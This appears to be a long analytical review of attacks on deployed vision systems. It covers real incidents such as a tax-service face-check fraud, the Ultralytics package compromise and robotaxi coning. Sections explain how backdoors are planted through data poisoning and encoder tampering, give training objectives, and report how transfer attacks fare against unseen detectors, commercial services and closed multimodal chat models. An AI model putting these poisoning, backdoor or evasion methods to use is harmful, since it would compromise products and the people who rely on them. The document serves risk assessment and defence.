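*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) compares academic attacks with what companies face. The idea came from a July 2022 research seminar, where several people from industry said that "real attackers guess".

The researchers first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and misuse, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations. A security company then gave them data from its working detector of phishing websites, which are fake pages that steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages, most of them unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found evasion techniques that had been around for decades.

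Facebook's spam filter, their next case, shows why optimising against one model may not be enough. Its early layers block large-scale attacks, including floods of test queries, and later layers mix machine learning with other methods. A spammer has to get past every layer. The system also combines results from several layers and delays its response, so the spammer gets little feedback.

The last case Apruzzese and colleagues describe is a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually count queries, which leaves out the time people spend on an attack. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found that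 only three gave any cost in money and none counted human effort. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues also point out, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, that researchers often study models in isolation, while companies use them inside larger pipelines.

This evidence is good for phishing and spam, but it is less informative about cameras. Spammers can easily make many attempts against a system they can't inspect. Someone attacking a product that uses a public vision model can download the same model and practise on it. They don't need to compute gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes and keeps whichever works best. On a downloaded model, each try takes very little compute and nobody at the firm sees it. So even if real attackers only guess, published weights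 can help them find changes that work.

### Comparing the costs

The most recent full statement of the sceptical case is a paper for companies by Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. They compare an ordinary model of accuracy A with a robust model whose accuracy is lower by z. A fraction p of all inputs are attacks. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model does no worse on attacks than on other inputs. The two error rates are then:

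ordinary: (1 − p)(1 − A) + p = 1 − A + Ap

robust: 1 − A + z

If all errors are equally harmful, the robust model is worth having only when its accuracy is less than Ap below the ordinary model's, where A is the ordinary model's accuracy and p is the share of inputs that are attacked. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacked, Ap is 0.0095, so the robust model's accuracy must be above 94.05%. That is demanding even before counting the extra cost of training.

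The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. If an error caused by an attack costs r times as much as an ordinary one, the break-even loss of accuracy becomes

z = rpA / (1 − p + rp).

With r = 100 and the other numbers unchanged, it rises from about 1 percentage point to about 48. A firm that sorts holiday photographs and one that builds pedestrian detectors for cars can reach opposite conclusions from the same formula.

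Raff and colleagues put the chance of a white-box attack near zero, because an attacker with complete knowledge of a firm's model and data has probably already broken into its computers and has easier options. This reasoning doesn't apply to a product that contains a public model, since anyone can download the weights. They note that outsiders can easily guess some details of vision systems because so many start from public pretrained networks. In the study they cite, attackers with such partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers who knew everything. Raff and colleagues also think robust models are worthwhile when a firm ships its model to users who can take the product apart, as with many phone apps and cameras.

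For many purposes, attackers have easier methods than optimising adversarial examples. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) states, "Generating adversarial examples is not the only method available to attackers."

| Attacker's aim | Simple method | What an optimised pattern might add |
|---|---|---|
| Make a car miss a stop sign | Cover the sign or knock it over | People still see a usable sign and leave it alone |
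| Get past a face camera and a guard | Wear a realistic mask | Little, if the pattern looks odd to the guard |
| Stop a robotaxi | Put a traffic cone on the bonnet | The attacker need not touch the car |
| Pass a remote face check | Feed it a false video | A way past software that looks for false videos |

None of the simple methods requires the product's weights.

### Attacks outside research

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American non-profit still updates, separates real incidents from researchers' exercises. Its best-known incident involving faces is a fraud against a Chinese tax service. The attackers obtained victims' identity details and sharp photographs of their faces from an online black market, registered accounts in the victims' names, and used a program to turn the photographs into videos with blinking eyes. On customised phones, a virtual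 camera app sent these videos to the face check in place of the real camera feed. The check accepted them, and the attackers issued invoices through the tax system.

*Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023), an entry in another public database, AVID, attributes the fraud to two people with a shell company. They began in 2018 and collected $77 million through the Shanghai tax office. AVID files the case under "Adversarial Example", but none of the steps MITRE lists involves an optimised pattern. The face in the video was the victim's, so a perfectly robust encoder would presumably have matched it too. The system failed because it accepted the phone's camera feed as genuine and classified the moving picture as a living person.

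The San Francisco protesters used much simpler equipment, traffic cones, to oppose the expansion of Waymo's and Cruise's robotaxi services. In July 2023, the activist group Safe Street Rebel posted a video showing how to disable a driverless taxi by placing a cone on its bonnet (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*). On 8 July, a Mission Local reporter followed four members on bicycles as they targeted three cars on their fourth night of coning in a week. By September the group had coned cars dozens of times, according to Urban@UW's *Armed with Traffic Cones, Protestors Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars* (2023), and each car was meant to stay immobilized until somebody removed the cone.

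Waymo and Cruise didn't tell the broadcaster KQED why traffic cones immobilized their cars, according to its article *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*. The cars may have detected the cones correctly and halted as a precaution. If so, the protesters stopped the cars without causing any error in the vision model.

One incident sounds closer to the academic attacks. PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, a copy of a MITRE record, reports that unknown attackers left "adversarial examples" in the logs of a commercial phishing detector. But the term can cover any input designed to mislead a model, including the old tricks that Apruzzese and colleagues found.

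The other cases involving faces are demonstrations. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* reports that MITRE's red team, which attacks systems to test them, fooled a commercial face identification service with a physical attack. Mitchell (2025), in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*, reported that a red team at the security firm iProov used widely available face-swap tools and a virtual camera to pass a mobile identity check in a test environment. The method was close to the one used in the tax fraud, but nobody lost money. Wang, Luo and Lau (2023), in *The Living Dead*, studied 18 face recognition kits for Android apps and showed that an attacker may not need a deepfake.

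The criminals and protesters in this record did not use optimised patterns, as far as anyone has documented their methods. The record is small, and the broadest search behind the claim dates from 2022. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about network intrusion detectors, still cites earlier work by Apruzzese for the statement that no real attacker is known to have used gradients to evade such a detector.

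### Replies to the argument from cost

Gilmer and colleagues grant that an attacker gains something from a change that people don't notice. The attacker can more easily deny making it, and it may keep working for longer. Eykholt and colleagues' stickers looked like ordinary graffiti, while the next passer-by may well remove a bag from a stop sign. Suppose a bag costs $5 and lasts an hour, while a sticker design costs $5,000 to develop and $20 to print, and each copy lasts 500 hours. On one sign, the sticker costs about $10 per hour of effect, twice as much as the bag. On ten signs it costs about $1 per hour, and if somebody else has already published a design that works, it costs four cents.

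Public models matter most when attacks are reused, because one person's work on a popular detector may serve attackers who could never have done it themselves. Some patterns are conspicuous, though. Raff and colleagues discuss a printed patch worn on a hat to defeat face recognition, and say onlookers can tell from a visible sticker that the wearer is hiding something. The same is true of Thys and colleagues' patch, at least if a person is watching the camera.

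Another reply is that attacks of this kind may leave no trace. If a patch hides a burglar from a detector, the alarm does not sound, and the owner may blame a faulty camera. Incident databases contain only what somebody noticed, understood and reported. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty in their slides, where they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". But one could use this reply to explain away any lack of evidence. It is most persuasive for hiding attacks on unattended cameras and least so for crashes, which investigators examine closely.

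The cost argument is also based on current prices, and expertise is getting cheaper. Chow and colleagues' attack already takes very little computing, so most of the expense is in paying for expertise, and AI agents that can break published defences would reduce that too. Meanwhile, firms are blocking some of the simple methods. Once a face check can recognise a virtual camera, the tax fraudsters' method stops working and the next cheapest one becomes attractive. Raff and colleagues write that if a company improves only its ordinary security, the adversarial attack "will eventually become the lowest-effort attack vector".

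## The view that tampered models and software are the greater danger

People who hold this view argue that tampering reaches further than an adversarial patch, which works only where somebody puts it. An attacker who alters the software or weights that integrators download has to succeed only once to compromise every product that installs the altered version. The usual acceptance test is unlikely to reveal the tampering, because it measures accuracy on ordinary pictures and an attacker can leave that accuracy almost unchanged.

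### The Ultralytics compromise

The best-documented case involving a public vision component is the December 2024 attack on the Ultralytics package, which had almost 60 million downloads at the time, according to Schneier. Ultralytics builds its releases automatically with GitHub Actions, a service that runs scripts when something happens in a code repository. One script, which had access to the project's passwords, handled code changes that outsiders proposed. It copied the name of the outsider's branch (their separate line of changes) directly into a command, so the project's build machine would run any command contained in the name.

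Ultralytics had already fixed this flaw once. According to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), the researcher Adnan Khan reported it on 14 August and the company fixed it the same day, but a new version reintroduced it ten days later.

On 4 December, an account called openimbot proposed two changes from branches with commands in their names. The commands fetched a script that stole access tokens and planted altered files in the build cache, a store of files that the release process reuses to save time. The public source code stayed clean, but the next release picked up the altered files. Four versions carried malicious code:

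| Version | Time on PyPI (UTC) | How the attacker got it there | What the added code did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | 4 Dec, 20:51 to 5 Dec, 09:15 | Poisoned build cache | Mined cryptocurrency once a program created a YOLO model |
| 8.3.42 | 5 Dec, 12:47 to 13:47 | Poisoned build cache | The same |
| 8.3.45 | 7 Dec, 01:41 to 10:08 | Direct upload with a leftover token | Sent out the computer's settings and a list of files as soon as a program imported the package |
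| 8.3.46 | 7 Dec, 02:27 to 10:09 | Direct upload with a leftover token | Mined cryptocurrency on Linux as soon as a program imported the package |

Mining uses a lot of processing power, which exposed the attack. Within three hours of the first release, a user of Google Colab, which rents out computers for machine learning, reported that Google had blocked their account for mining. Others noticed processors running at 100%, and early the next morning somebody pointed out that the package on PyPI didn't match the public source code. After 8.3.41 was removed, the company's chief executive, Glenn Jocher, triggered a new release, 8.3.42, but it went through the same cache and contained the same miner.

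Schulz, Tracey and colleagues found in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (2024) that versions 8.3.43 and 8.3.44 were clean, but the official advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024), lists all six versions from 8.3.41 to 8.3.46 as affected.

Version 8.3.45 could have done more lasting damage than the miners, because it stole computers' environment settings, which often include passwords and access keys. The attacker sent the stolen data to a free web service that stores only the first 100 messages per address, and the address for Linux machines filled up in 43 seconds. Schulz and colleagues read these messages and found that they came from 24 IP addresses, with 44 of the 100 sent from GitHub Actions. The 43 seconds are therefore mostly a measure of how quickly automated systems install a new release, and a much weaker measure of how many firms the attacker reached.

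PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains how investigators told the two rounds apart. Ultralytics used attestations, which are signed records of the repository and build process that produced a file. The attestations for the first two versions correctly named Ultralytics' build process, so investigators knew the attacker had got in during the build or before it. The last two versions had no attestations, and no activity in the source repository accounted for them. The attacker had uploaded them with an old access token that nobody had revoked.

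PyPI advised publishers to check their build scripts for unsafe patterns, avoid shared caches when building releases, and fix every dependency to an exact version with a checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents). It also recommended two-factor authentication and short-lived credentials in place of permanent tokens. After an attack, a project should replace all its long-lived passwords and tokens, since the attacker has probably copied them. Ultralytics did not do this in time, and a second attack followed two days after the first.

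Other projects have since suffered similar attacks. *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (2026) counts ten build-workflow compromises by May 2026, six of which led to a malicious package on PyPI. In one of these, attackers obtained the publishing token for LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, through an earlier attack on Trivy, a tool that scans for security flaws.

### Why the weights matter to this argument

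The Ultralytics attacker did not alter the model weights. Some users suspected tampering because scanners had flagged several Ultralytics models on Hugging Face as malicious, but Schulz and colleagues examined the flagged files and judged the warnings to be false alarms. A detector run from an infected installation would presumably have kept detecting people and cars as before while the computer mined Monero in the background.

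The incident is therefore good evidence that attackers can take over the distribution of a popular vision package. It also suggests that they could change what the package's models see, though it is no evidence that they want to. The attacker altered the part of the package that downloads files, and the same access would probably have been enough to make it fetch different weights. That change would probably have been harder to notice, because different weights would not have made users' processors run at 100%.

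### How an attacker plants a backdoor

The commonest method is data poisoning. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small coloured square, to some of the training pictures and changes their labels. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR*, write the training objective for a backdoored detector as two sums:

min Σ L(f(x), y) + Σ L(f(T(x)), η(y))

The first sum covers the clean pictures x with their correct labels y, as in ordinary training. The second covers the poisoned pictures, where T adds the trigger and η replaces the correct label with the attacker's, for example by deleting every person from the list of objects in the picture. Training adjusts the weights of the model f until both losses L are small, so the model learns its normal task and the attacker's rule together.

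An integrator who tests the finished model on held-out pictures checks only the first sum, because none of those pictures contains the trigger. Trying every possible trigger is infeasible, because a coloured patch of 20 by 20 pixels has 1,200 values with 256 possible settings each, or about 10²⁸⁹⁰ different patches.

An attacker who trains the model can also build in a backdoor triggered by almost any object they choose, so they do not have to search for a pattern that fools an untampered model.

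Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced this kind of attack in *BadNets* (2017). Their model for American road signs worked normally, except that it labelled stop signs with a particular sticker as speed limit signs. They then retrained the network for a different task, as an integrator might, without using any poisoned images. The new task didn't have the old labels, so the sticker could no longer trigger the original mislabelling, but it still reduced the new model's accuracy by 25% on average.

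Jia, Liu and Gong (2022) took up the case of shared encoders in *BadEncoder*. The attacker starts with a clean encoder E and trains an altered copy E′ to satisfy two conditions:

E′(x) ≈ E(x) for ordinary pictures, and

E′(x with trigger) ≈ E′(r),

where r is a reference picture of the attacker's choice, such as a photograph of a particular road sign. Any classifier that an integrator later builds on E′, even one the attacker has never seen, will tend to give every picture with the trigger the same label as r. Jia and colleagues planted backdoors in several encoders in this way, including OpenAI's CLIP, while the classifiers built on them stayed accurate on clean pictures.

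### Backdoors in object detectors

A trigger in front of a real camera can appear anywhere in the picture, at any size and from any side. Liu and colleagues found that this defeats the simplest backdoors. They trained DETR, a public detector, to label every object as a person when the picture contained a BadNets-style patch, which they always placed in the top left corner. The attack worked on 85% of objects when the patch was in that corner, but on only 4% when averaged over positions across the whole picture.

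Their own attack, DETOUR, uses an ordinary mug as the trigger. They photographed the mug from many angles and added it to the training pictures at different sizes and positions, which raised the average success rate across positions to 83%. The average was 99% for an attack that hides every object of one class. In most versions of the attack, the detector's mAP on clean pictures fell by about two points or less from its normal 72. An attack that fills the picture with false objects of random classes lowered it by nearly eight points, and an integrator who knew what score to expect might notice that.

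The attacker in this study is a malicious model provider who controls the training and publishes the model for others to download, and so can poison a large share of the data. Liu and colleagues poisoned 30% of the pictures for attacks that change labels and 70% for attacks that hide objects. They call the attack practical, but they tested it by pasting photographs of the mug into other pictures. A real mug, poorly lit and half hidden, would be a harder test.

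### Backdoors in face systems

A face recognition system contains several models, and an attacker can choose which one to poison. In *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Face Detection*, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) planted two kinds of backdoor in RetinaFace, a face detector that also marks facial landmarks. One makes the detector report a face wherever the trigger appears. The other leaves the box around a real face unchanged but rotates the landmarks, so the alignment step passes on a tilted face.

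The same group then tested whether such errors survive the rest of the pipeline. In *SoK* (2025), Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues tried 20 combinations of detector, spoof detector (the model that performs the liveness check) and encoder in 15 attack scenarios, and concluded that one backdoored model is enough to compromise the whole system. In their main scenario, an insider enrols while wearing the trigger, such as a pair of glasses or a patterned mask. An outsider later wears the same trigger, and the system matches the outsider to the insider's record. This attack therefore requires a poisoned model, an accomplice who can enrol, and an enrolment process that allows the accessory.

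Researchers disagree about how easily an attacker can plant a backdoor in a face encoder. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes an early "master key" attack, in which one person's face matches anybody's. Poisoning 1% of the training data gave a success rate above 90%, but the attacker also designed and trained the network. Voth (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, found that ordinary backdoors work poorly in encoders that must recognise people outside the training data, and designed a special training loss to make them work. Le Roux and colleagues reply that data poisoning alone is enough. The disagreement matters because many more people can add pictures to a training set than can change the training program.

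Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025) poisoned the training data of spoof detectors in *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*. They blended features of one spoof image, a face shown on a screen, into pictures of live faces, which still look almost the same to a person. A detector trained on these pictures, labeled "live", may then accept that spoof as a live face.

The results differ a lot between detectors and tests. Here they are beside the other attacks with published rates:

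| Attack | Poisoned share of training data | Success with the trigger | Performance on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master key in a face verification model | 1% | Above 90% | 94% accuracy |
| Liu and colleagues: label every object a person | 30% | 83% | mAP 70.2 (clean model: 72.2) |
| Liu and colleagues: hide one class of object | 70% | 99% | mAP 71.7 (clean model: 72.2) |
| Iwamatsu and colleagues: STDN spoof detector | 50% | 100% | 19.1% error (before: 12.7%) |
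| Iwamatsu and colleagues: PatchNet spoof detector, easier test | 60% | 100% | 2.0% error (before: 2.6%) |
| Iwamatsu and colleagues: PatchNet spoof detector, new cameras | 80% | 43% | 8.0% error (before: 8.4%) |

Iwamatsu and colleagues write that the error rate of the STDN detector showed almost no change, but their table shows it rising by half. A developer who tracked this rate would have had a reason to investigate. The poisoning rates are also very high. Someone who plants a few pictures on the web will not end up supplying half of a training set, so attacks like these mostly suit an attacker who supplies the whole dataset or the finished model.

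### What the available controls can catch

Signatures and attestations show who published a file and whether anybody has changed it since. PyPI (2024) introduced attestations shortly before the Ultralytics attack, and publishers had already issued more than 20,000 of them. An installer that required one would have rejected versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 but accepted 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, which Ultralytics' real build process had produced. *PyPI on Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack* (Gooding, 2024) reports that Ultralytics claimed the attack had bypassed this kind of signing, and that PyPI rejected the claim. PyPI seems to be right, because the signatures were correct, but a correct signature doesn't make an infected build safe. A malicious model provider can also put a correct signature on a backdoored model.

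An integrator who pins dependencies to exact versions and checksums avoids installing new releases as soon as they come out. A firm that had kept its Ultralytics package at 8.3.40 that week would have kept all four bad releases out of its products. However, somebody has to decide when to upgrade, and a checksum can't reveal a problem in a file that was bad from the start. PyPI has also added a quarantine that lets its administrators block a suspect project while they investigate. This could shorten delays like the one on 7 December, when 8.3.45 stayed available for six hours after Khan had publicly called it malicious.

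Developers have often saved weights in Python's pickle format, which can include instructions that run when somebody opens the file. Safetensors, a newer format, prevents this by storing only the numbers and a description of their layout. Scanners can look for suspicious instructions in pickle files, but the Ultralytics false alarms came from a legitimate instruction that malware also uses. A safer format would not have stopped the miner, which was in the package's code, and would not keep out a backdoor, because a backdoor consists of ordinary weights.

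A bill of materials lists the components of a product. Versions for AI also list the models and datasets and where each came from. After an attack like this one, a firm with an up-to-date list can search it for the affected version numbers instead of inspecting every product. But the list includes only what suppliers declare, and a supplier who has poisoned a dataset will not declare it.

An integrator has to examine the model to find a backdoor in its weights. One common approach is to search, for each class, for the smallest pattern that makes the model put almost any picture in that class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, it may be a backdoor's target. But models without backdoors have such patterns too, as Chow and colleagues' universal hiding pattern showed, so a scanner can mistake an ordinary weakness for a planted one.

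IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, spent several years on this problem in its TrojAI programme. Teams received large collections of models and had to estimate the chance that each one had a backdoor. The better detection programs did much better than chance, either by reconstructing triggers or by learning to recognise statistical traces in the weights. The second method learns from models already labelled as clean or backdoored, so good scores don't guarantee good results on a model with a new architecture or a new kind of trigger. The programme also found "natural" trojans, patterns that act like triggers in models nobody has tampered with.

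In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) looked for triggers that a person could wear, such as green sunglasses or a red hat. For a network they knew to be compromised, their method's top five guesses included the right object 74% of the time, compared with 56% for trying everything. That is useful to an investigator who already suspects a model, although the method would still miss the trigger about one time in four.

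Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Correction*, inspect the pictures instead of the model. Five vision-language models, which can answer questions about an image, vote on whether a face picture contains a trigger, and the system then adds calculated noise to cancel the effect of any trigger it finds. They report 100% accuracy in detecting and correcting poisoned pictures. That result calls for some caution because an attacker who knew about the vote could look for a trigger that most of the five models would classify as normal, such as glasses or make-up.

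Retraining is a defence that integrators often apply unintentionally, because they fine-tune the model anyway. *A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks* (2024) reports a test in which a BadNets backdoor in a face recognition model worked 83% of the time. Fine-tuning cut this to 3%, and removing little-used parts of the network before retraining cut it to 11%. However, the dataset had only 14 pictures per person, which makes a network lose what it learned more easily, and the paper's main subject is a method that helps backdoors survive such defences. Many integrators also freeze the encoder and train only a new part on top, which leaves a backdoor like BadEncoder's in place.

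### The shortage of real cases

The main objection to this view is that almost all the evidence about poisoned weights comes from laboratories. As of December 2026, there appeared to be no publicly documented case of a backdoor in vision weights harming a deployed product. The known attacks on suppliers, including the one on Ultralytics, used ordinary malware to steal passwords or computing power.

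Some face recognition researchers also doubt that outsiders could carry out these attacks. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) calls backdoors that require changes to the training data "far from feasible", because attackers often know nothing about the system they want to fool. This argument is good for a firm that trains its own model in private, but weaker for a product built on a public model, because an attacker can publish a tampered model without knowing who will use it. The attacker still has to persuade people to use the model, and downloads are concentrated on a few well-known ones. An attacker would therefore probably have to break into a popular publisher, as happened to Ultralytics, or wait a long time for a new model to gain users.

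Reaching every user is also worth less with a backdoor than with a cryptocurrency miner, which earns money on each machine that runs it. A backdoor in a detector gains the attacker nothing until somebody carries the trigger to a camera whose product contains the poisoned weights, and the attacker usually won't know which cameras those are. This may be why the Ultralytics attacker, who had control over the releases of one of the world's most popular detectors, used it to mine cryptocurrency.

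The lack of known cases is only moderate evidence that backdoors are rare, because integrators seldom scan the weights they download and a backdoor, like a hiding attack on an unattended camera, can pass for an ordinary fault. Malicious software in vision packages is an established danger, while poisoned weights are a plausible one. Poisoning is most plausible where a supplier trains a model for a particular customer and an insider can enrol a face, because that attacker knows which camera to approach.

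## Does keeping a product's model secret protect it?

Many integrators never publish the weights they ship, and some don't say which model they started from. An attacker who can't get a product's weights can still try a transfer attack from a similar public model. If such attacks usually work, published weights endanger even products that don't use them. If they usually fail, an attacker first has to identify or copy the product's own model.

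### Why attacks transfer

Two models that were trained on photographs to recognise stop signs probably both rely on detecting a red octagon. A change that disrupts a feature in one model tends to disrupt it in any other model that relies on it.

The earlier example of a weighted sum, in which changes of 4/255 raised the score by 2.36, also shows what partial agreement between models is worth. Suppose a private model has weights of the same size, but only 65% of them have the same sign as the surrogate's. The other 35% of the pushes now work against the attacker, so the score rises by

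(0.65 − 0.35) × 2.36 ≈ 0.71.

That rise is over a hundred times the typical effect of random noise, but it is too small to lift a score of −2 above zero. If the attacker allows changes of up to 16/255, a common limit in transfer studies, the score rises by about 2.83 and the private model detects a face.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than a hundred transfer attacks under that limit. They mostly used ResNet-50, a public classifier, as the surrogate, and tested the altered pictures on models the attack had not used. These included four vision transformers, two of which, ViT and Swin, appear in the table. It gives the share of pictures that each model labelled wrongly:

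| How the attack makes its changes | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | ViT (unseen) | Swin (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small steps | 99.6% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Small steps with momentum | 99.9% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| Randomly resized and padded copies | 98.7% | 27.5% | 45.3% |
| Four surrogates at once | 99.4% | 32.2% | 65.3% |
| Inner features | 98.4% | 52.7% | 82.3% |
| Random transformations and perturbations | 99.8% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

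The plain many-step attack overfits to quirks of ResNet-50 that other models don't share. Momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next, reduces this a little. Varying the input forces the attacker to find a change that survives resizing, which is less likely to depend on exactly how one model treats the pixels. Using several surrogates also helps because a quirk of one is not much use against the others. Attacks on inner features ignore the final scores and disturb intermediate layers, where the network represents parts of objects. The one in the table is designed to separate features peculiar to the surrogate from those that other models probably use.

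Making a private model give a particular wrong answer is harder. The SU method produced the chosen label for every picture on ResNet-50 but for only 0.9% of pictures on ViT, where another method, L2T, reached 41.5%. Wang, Ge and colleagues also found that several newer attacks did worse than older ones under the same conditions, so individual papers' claims of steady progress call for some caution.

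### Commercial services

Image-labelling services are a more realistic test, because outsiders know neither the model nor its training data. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked services from Amazon, Google, Baidu and Alibaba. They made 36,000 altered pictures from 200 originals for each of two tasks, labelling objects and classifying gender, using 180 combinations of surrogate, training data and attack method. The attacks did poorly on average, although some simple ones worked fairly consistently. No architecture was reliably the best surrogate, and simple surrogates were not reliably better than complex ones, so an attacker would have had trouble choosing the right public model as a surrogate in advance.

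Later studies report much higher rates. In *StyLess* (2023), an attack made on ResNet-50 alone changed Google's top label for 85.2% of 1,000 pictures. *S⁴ST* (2024) tried to make services from Google, Microsoft and Baidu return a chosen label, and succeeded 69.6% of the time using ResNet-50 alone and 91.7% using several surrogates. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) had reported success on 342 of 500 pictures (68.4%) against Google's service. Both of these targeted tests used a lenient standard, counting an attack as successful if the chosen label appeared anywhere among the labels returned.

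Results for chat models that accept images are mixed. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), attacks made on one open model worked on GPT-4o 13% to 16% of the time. Using two open models raised this to 41%, and adding more raised it only to 45%. These figures are rounded and preliminary, but a second test suggests a reason for them. An attack that worked on 82% of pictures with a CLIP encoder worked on 45% with SigLIP and 39% with InternViT, so part of what transfers may be a weakness of CLIP. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found small GPT-5 models harder to fool than small GPT-4.1 models. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that a newer attack had an average success rate of 66.7% on five closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 21.5 points above the best earlier method it tested.

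### Patches on an unseen detector

All of those attacks edit image files. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, wanted a printable patch that works on detectors the attacker doesn't have. Their method, AdvAD, optimises one patch against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together. It lowers

average objectness × class loss + λ × roughness,

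where roughness adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and λ sets how much that counts. The program keeps adjusting the weight of each detector so that neither dominates. It also blanks out random parts of the patch during training, which spreads the effect over the whole pattern.

The researchers then pasted the patch over objects in COCO pictures and measured mAP:

| Patch | YOLOv5 (used) | Faster R-CNN (used) | SSD (unseen) |
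|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 58.89 | 46.95 | 56.89 |
| Plain white | 53.75 | 45.61 | 52.07 |
| AdvAD | 23.61 | 29.27 | 32.08 |

The grey patch is the right baseline because covering part of an object with anything makes it harder to detect. If Zhu and colleagues had compared AdvAD with uncovered pictures, their result would have combined this effect with the pattern's. On SSD, the pattern causes a loss of 24.81 points, or 44%, relative to the grey patch. The loss is 38% relative to a white patch, which hides objects slightly better than grey.

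Another comparison in the same paper shows how much protection SSD gained from being hidden from the attacker. A patch made with Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5 as surrogates lowered SSD's mAP to 32.08. Replacing Faster R-CNN with SSD lowered it further, to 21.00, while replacing YOLOv5 with SSD brought it to 29.03 and using all three detectors brought it to 30.65. Secrecy therefore preserved between about 1 and 11 points of SSD's mAP, which is small compared with the damage the patch did without access to SSD.

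However, SSD is an old detector and was the only unseen one tested. Zhu and colleagues also printed the patch and filmed it in real scenes, but they show only example pictures and report no success rates.

### Newer detectors

The benchmark by Winter and colleagues, from the French research institute CEA List, is more encouraging for anyone with a modern detector. It covers attacks that alter the whole picture and leaves out patches. The researchers took seven detectors trained on COCO and tested them on another public collection, VOC2007. Two of the attacks, CAA and EBAD, try to change labels and use YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN as surrogates. A third, OSFD, distorts inner features and needs only one surrogate, here YOLOv3. The table gives the share of its normal mAP that each unseen detector lost:

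| Unseen detector | Backbone | CAA | EBAD | OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 41.2% | 39.0% | 92.6% |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 54.7% | 53.9% | 89.5% |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T | 15.8% | 17.1% | 85.5% |
| YOLOX | CSPNet | 10.6% | 12.1% | 84.3% |
| DINO | Swin-L | 3.8% | 4.5% | 27.3% |

The attacks' limits on how much they can change a picture are hard to compare. CAA and EBAD both had a nominal limit of 30 on the 0–255 brightness scale, but EBAD applies it to the finished picture and CAA applies it to each step of the attack. OSFD had a nominal limit of 5, and its finished changes reached 7. These changes were still more visible than EBAD's at a limit of 10, scoring nearly twice as high on a measure designed to match human perception.

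Winter and colleagues conclude that modern attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based detectors, but their evidence is mostly from DINO. DETR, another transformer detector, and Mask R-CNN, tested with a transformer backbone, both lost more than 85% of their mAP to the OSFD attack. DINO's mAP loss rose from 27.3% to 40.2% when the researchers crafted OSFD using Mask R-CNN, whose backbone belongs to the same Swin family as DINO's. Part of DINO's apparent strength may therefore come from poorly matched surrogates. The benchmark never used DINO itself as a surrogate, and AdvAD's patch has not been tested on DINO, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

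Small differences in software can also stop an attack. Chow and colleagues' hiding attack cut the mAP of one YOLOv3 implementation from 78.72 to 17.22, but reduced another's only from 75.84 to 66.87. AFOG, a recent attack, cut DETR's mAP to 13.23 on images kept at the size the attack had scaled them to. When the researchers returned the images to their original size, DETR scored 66.56. An integrator that resizes images in its own way may get some protection by accident, though an attacker who expects this can include resizing in the optimisation.

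### Robust models as surrogates

Adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples, makes that model harder to attack directly. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found that it also makes the model a better surrogate. They trained 36 image classifiers this way and compared them with ordinary versions. For the transfer test they used four architectures as surrogates and eight as targets, each in an ordinary and a robust version. These are the targets' average accuracies on 2,000 altered pictures:

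| Surrogate | Ordinary target | Robust target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Robust | 26.58% | 13.16% |

To explain this, Awad and colleagues mapped which pixels mattered most to each model. In a picture of an ostrich, an ordinary network relied on feather texture and patches of background, while its robust version relied on the head, body and legs. Other models, especially robust ones, are more likely to use those parts too.

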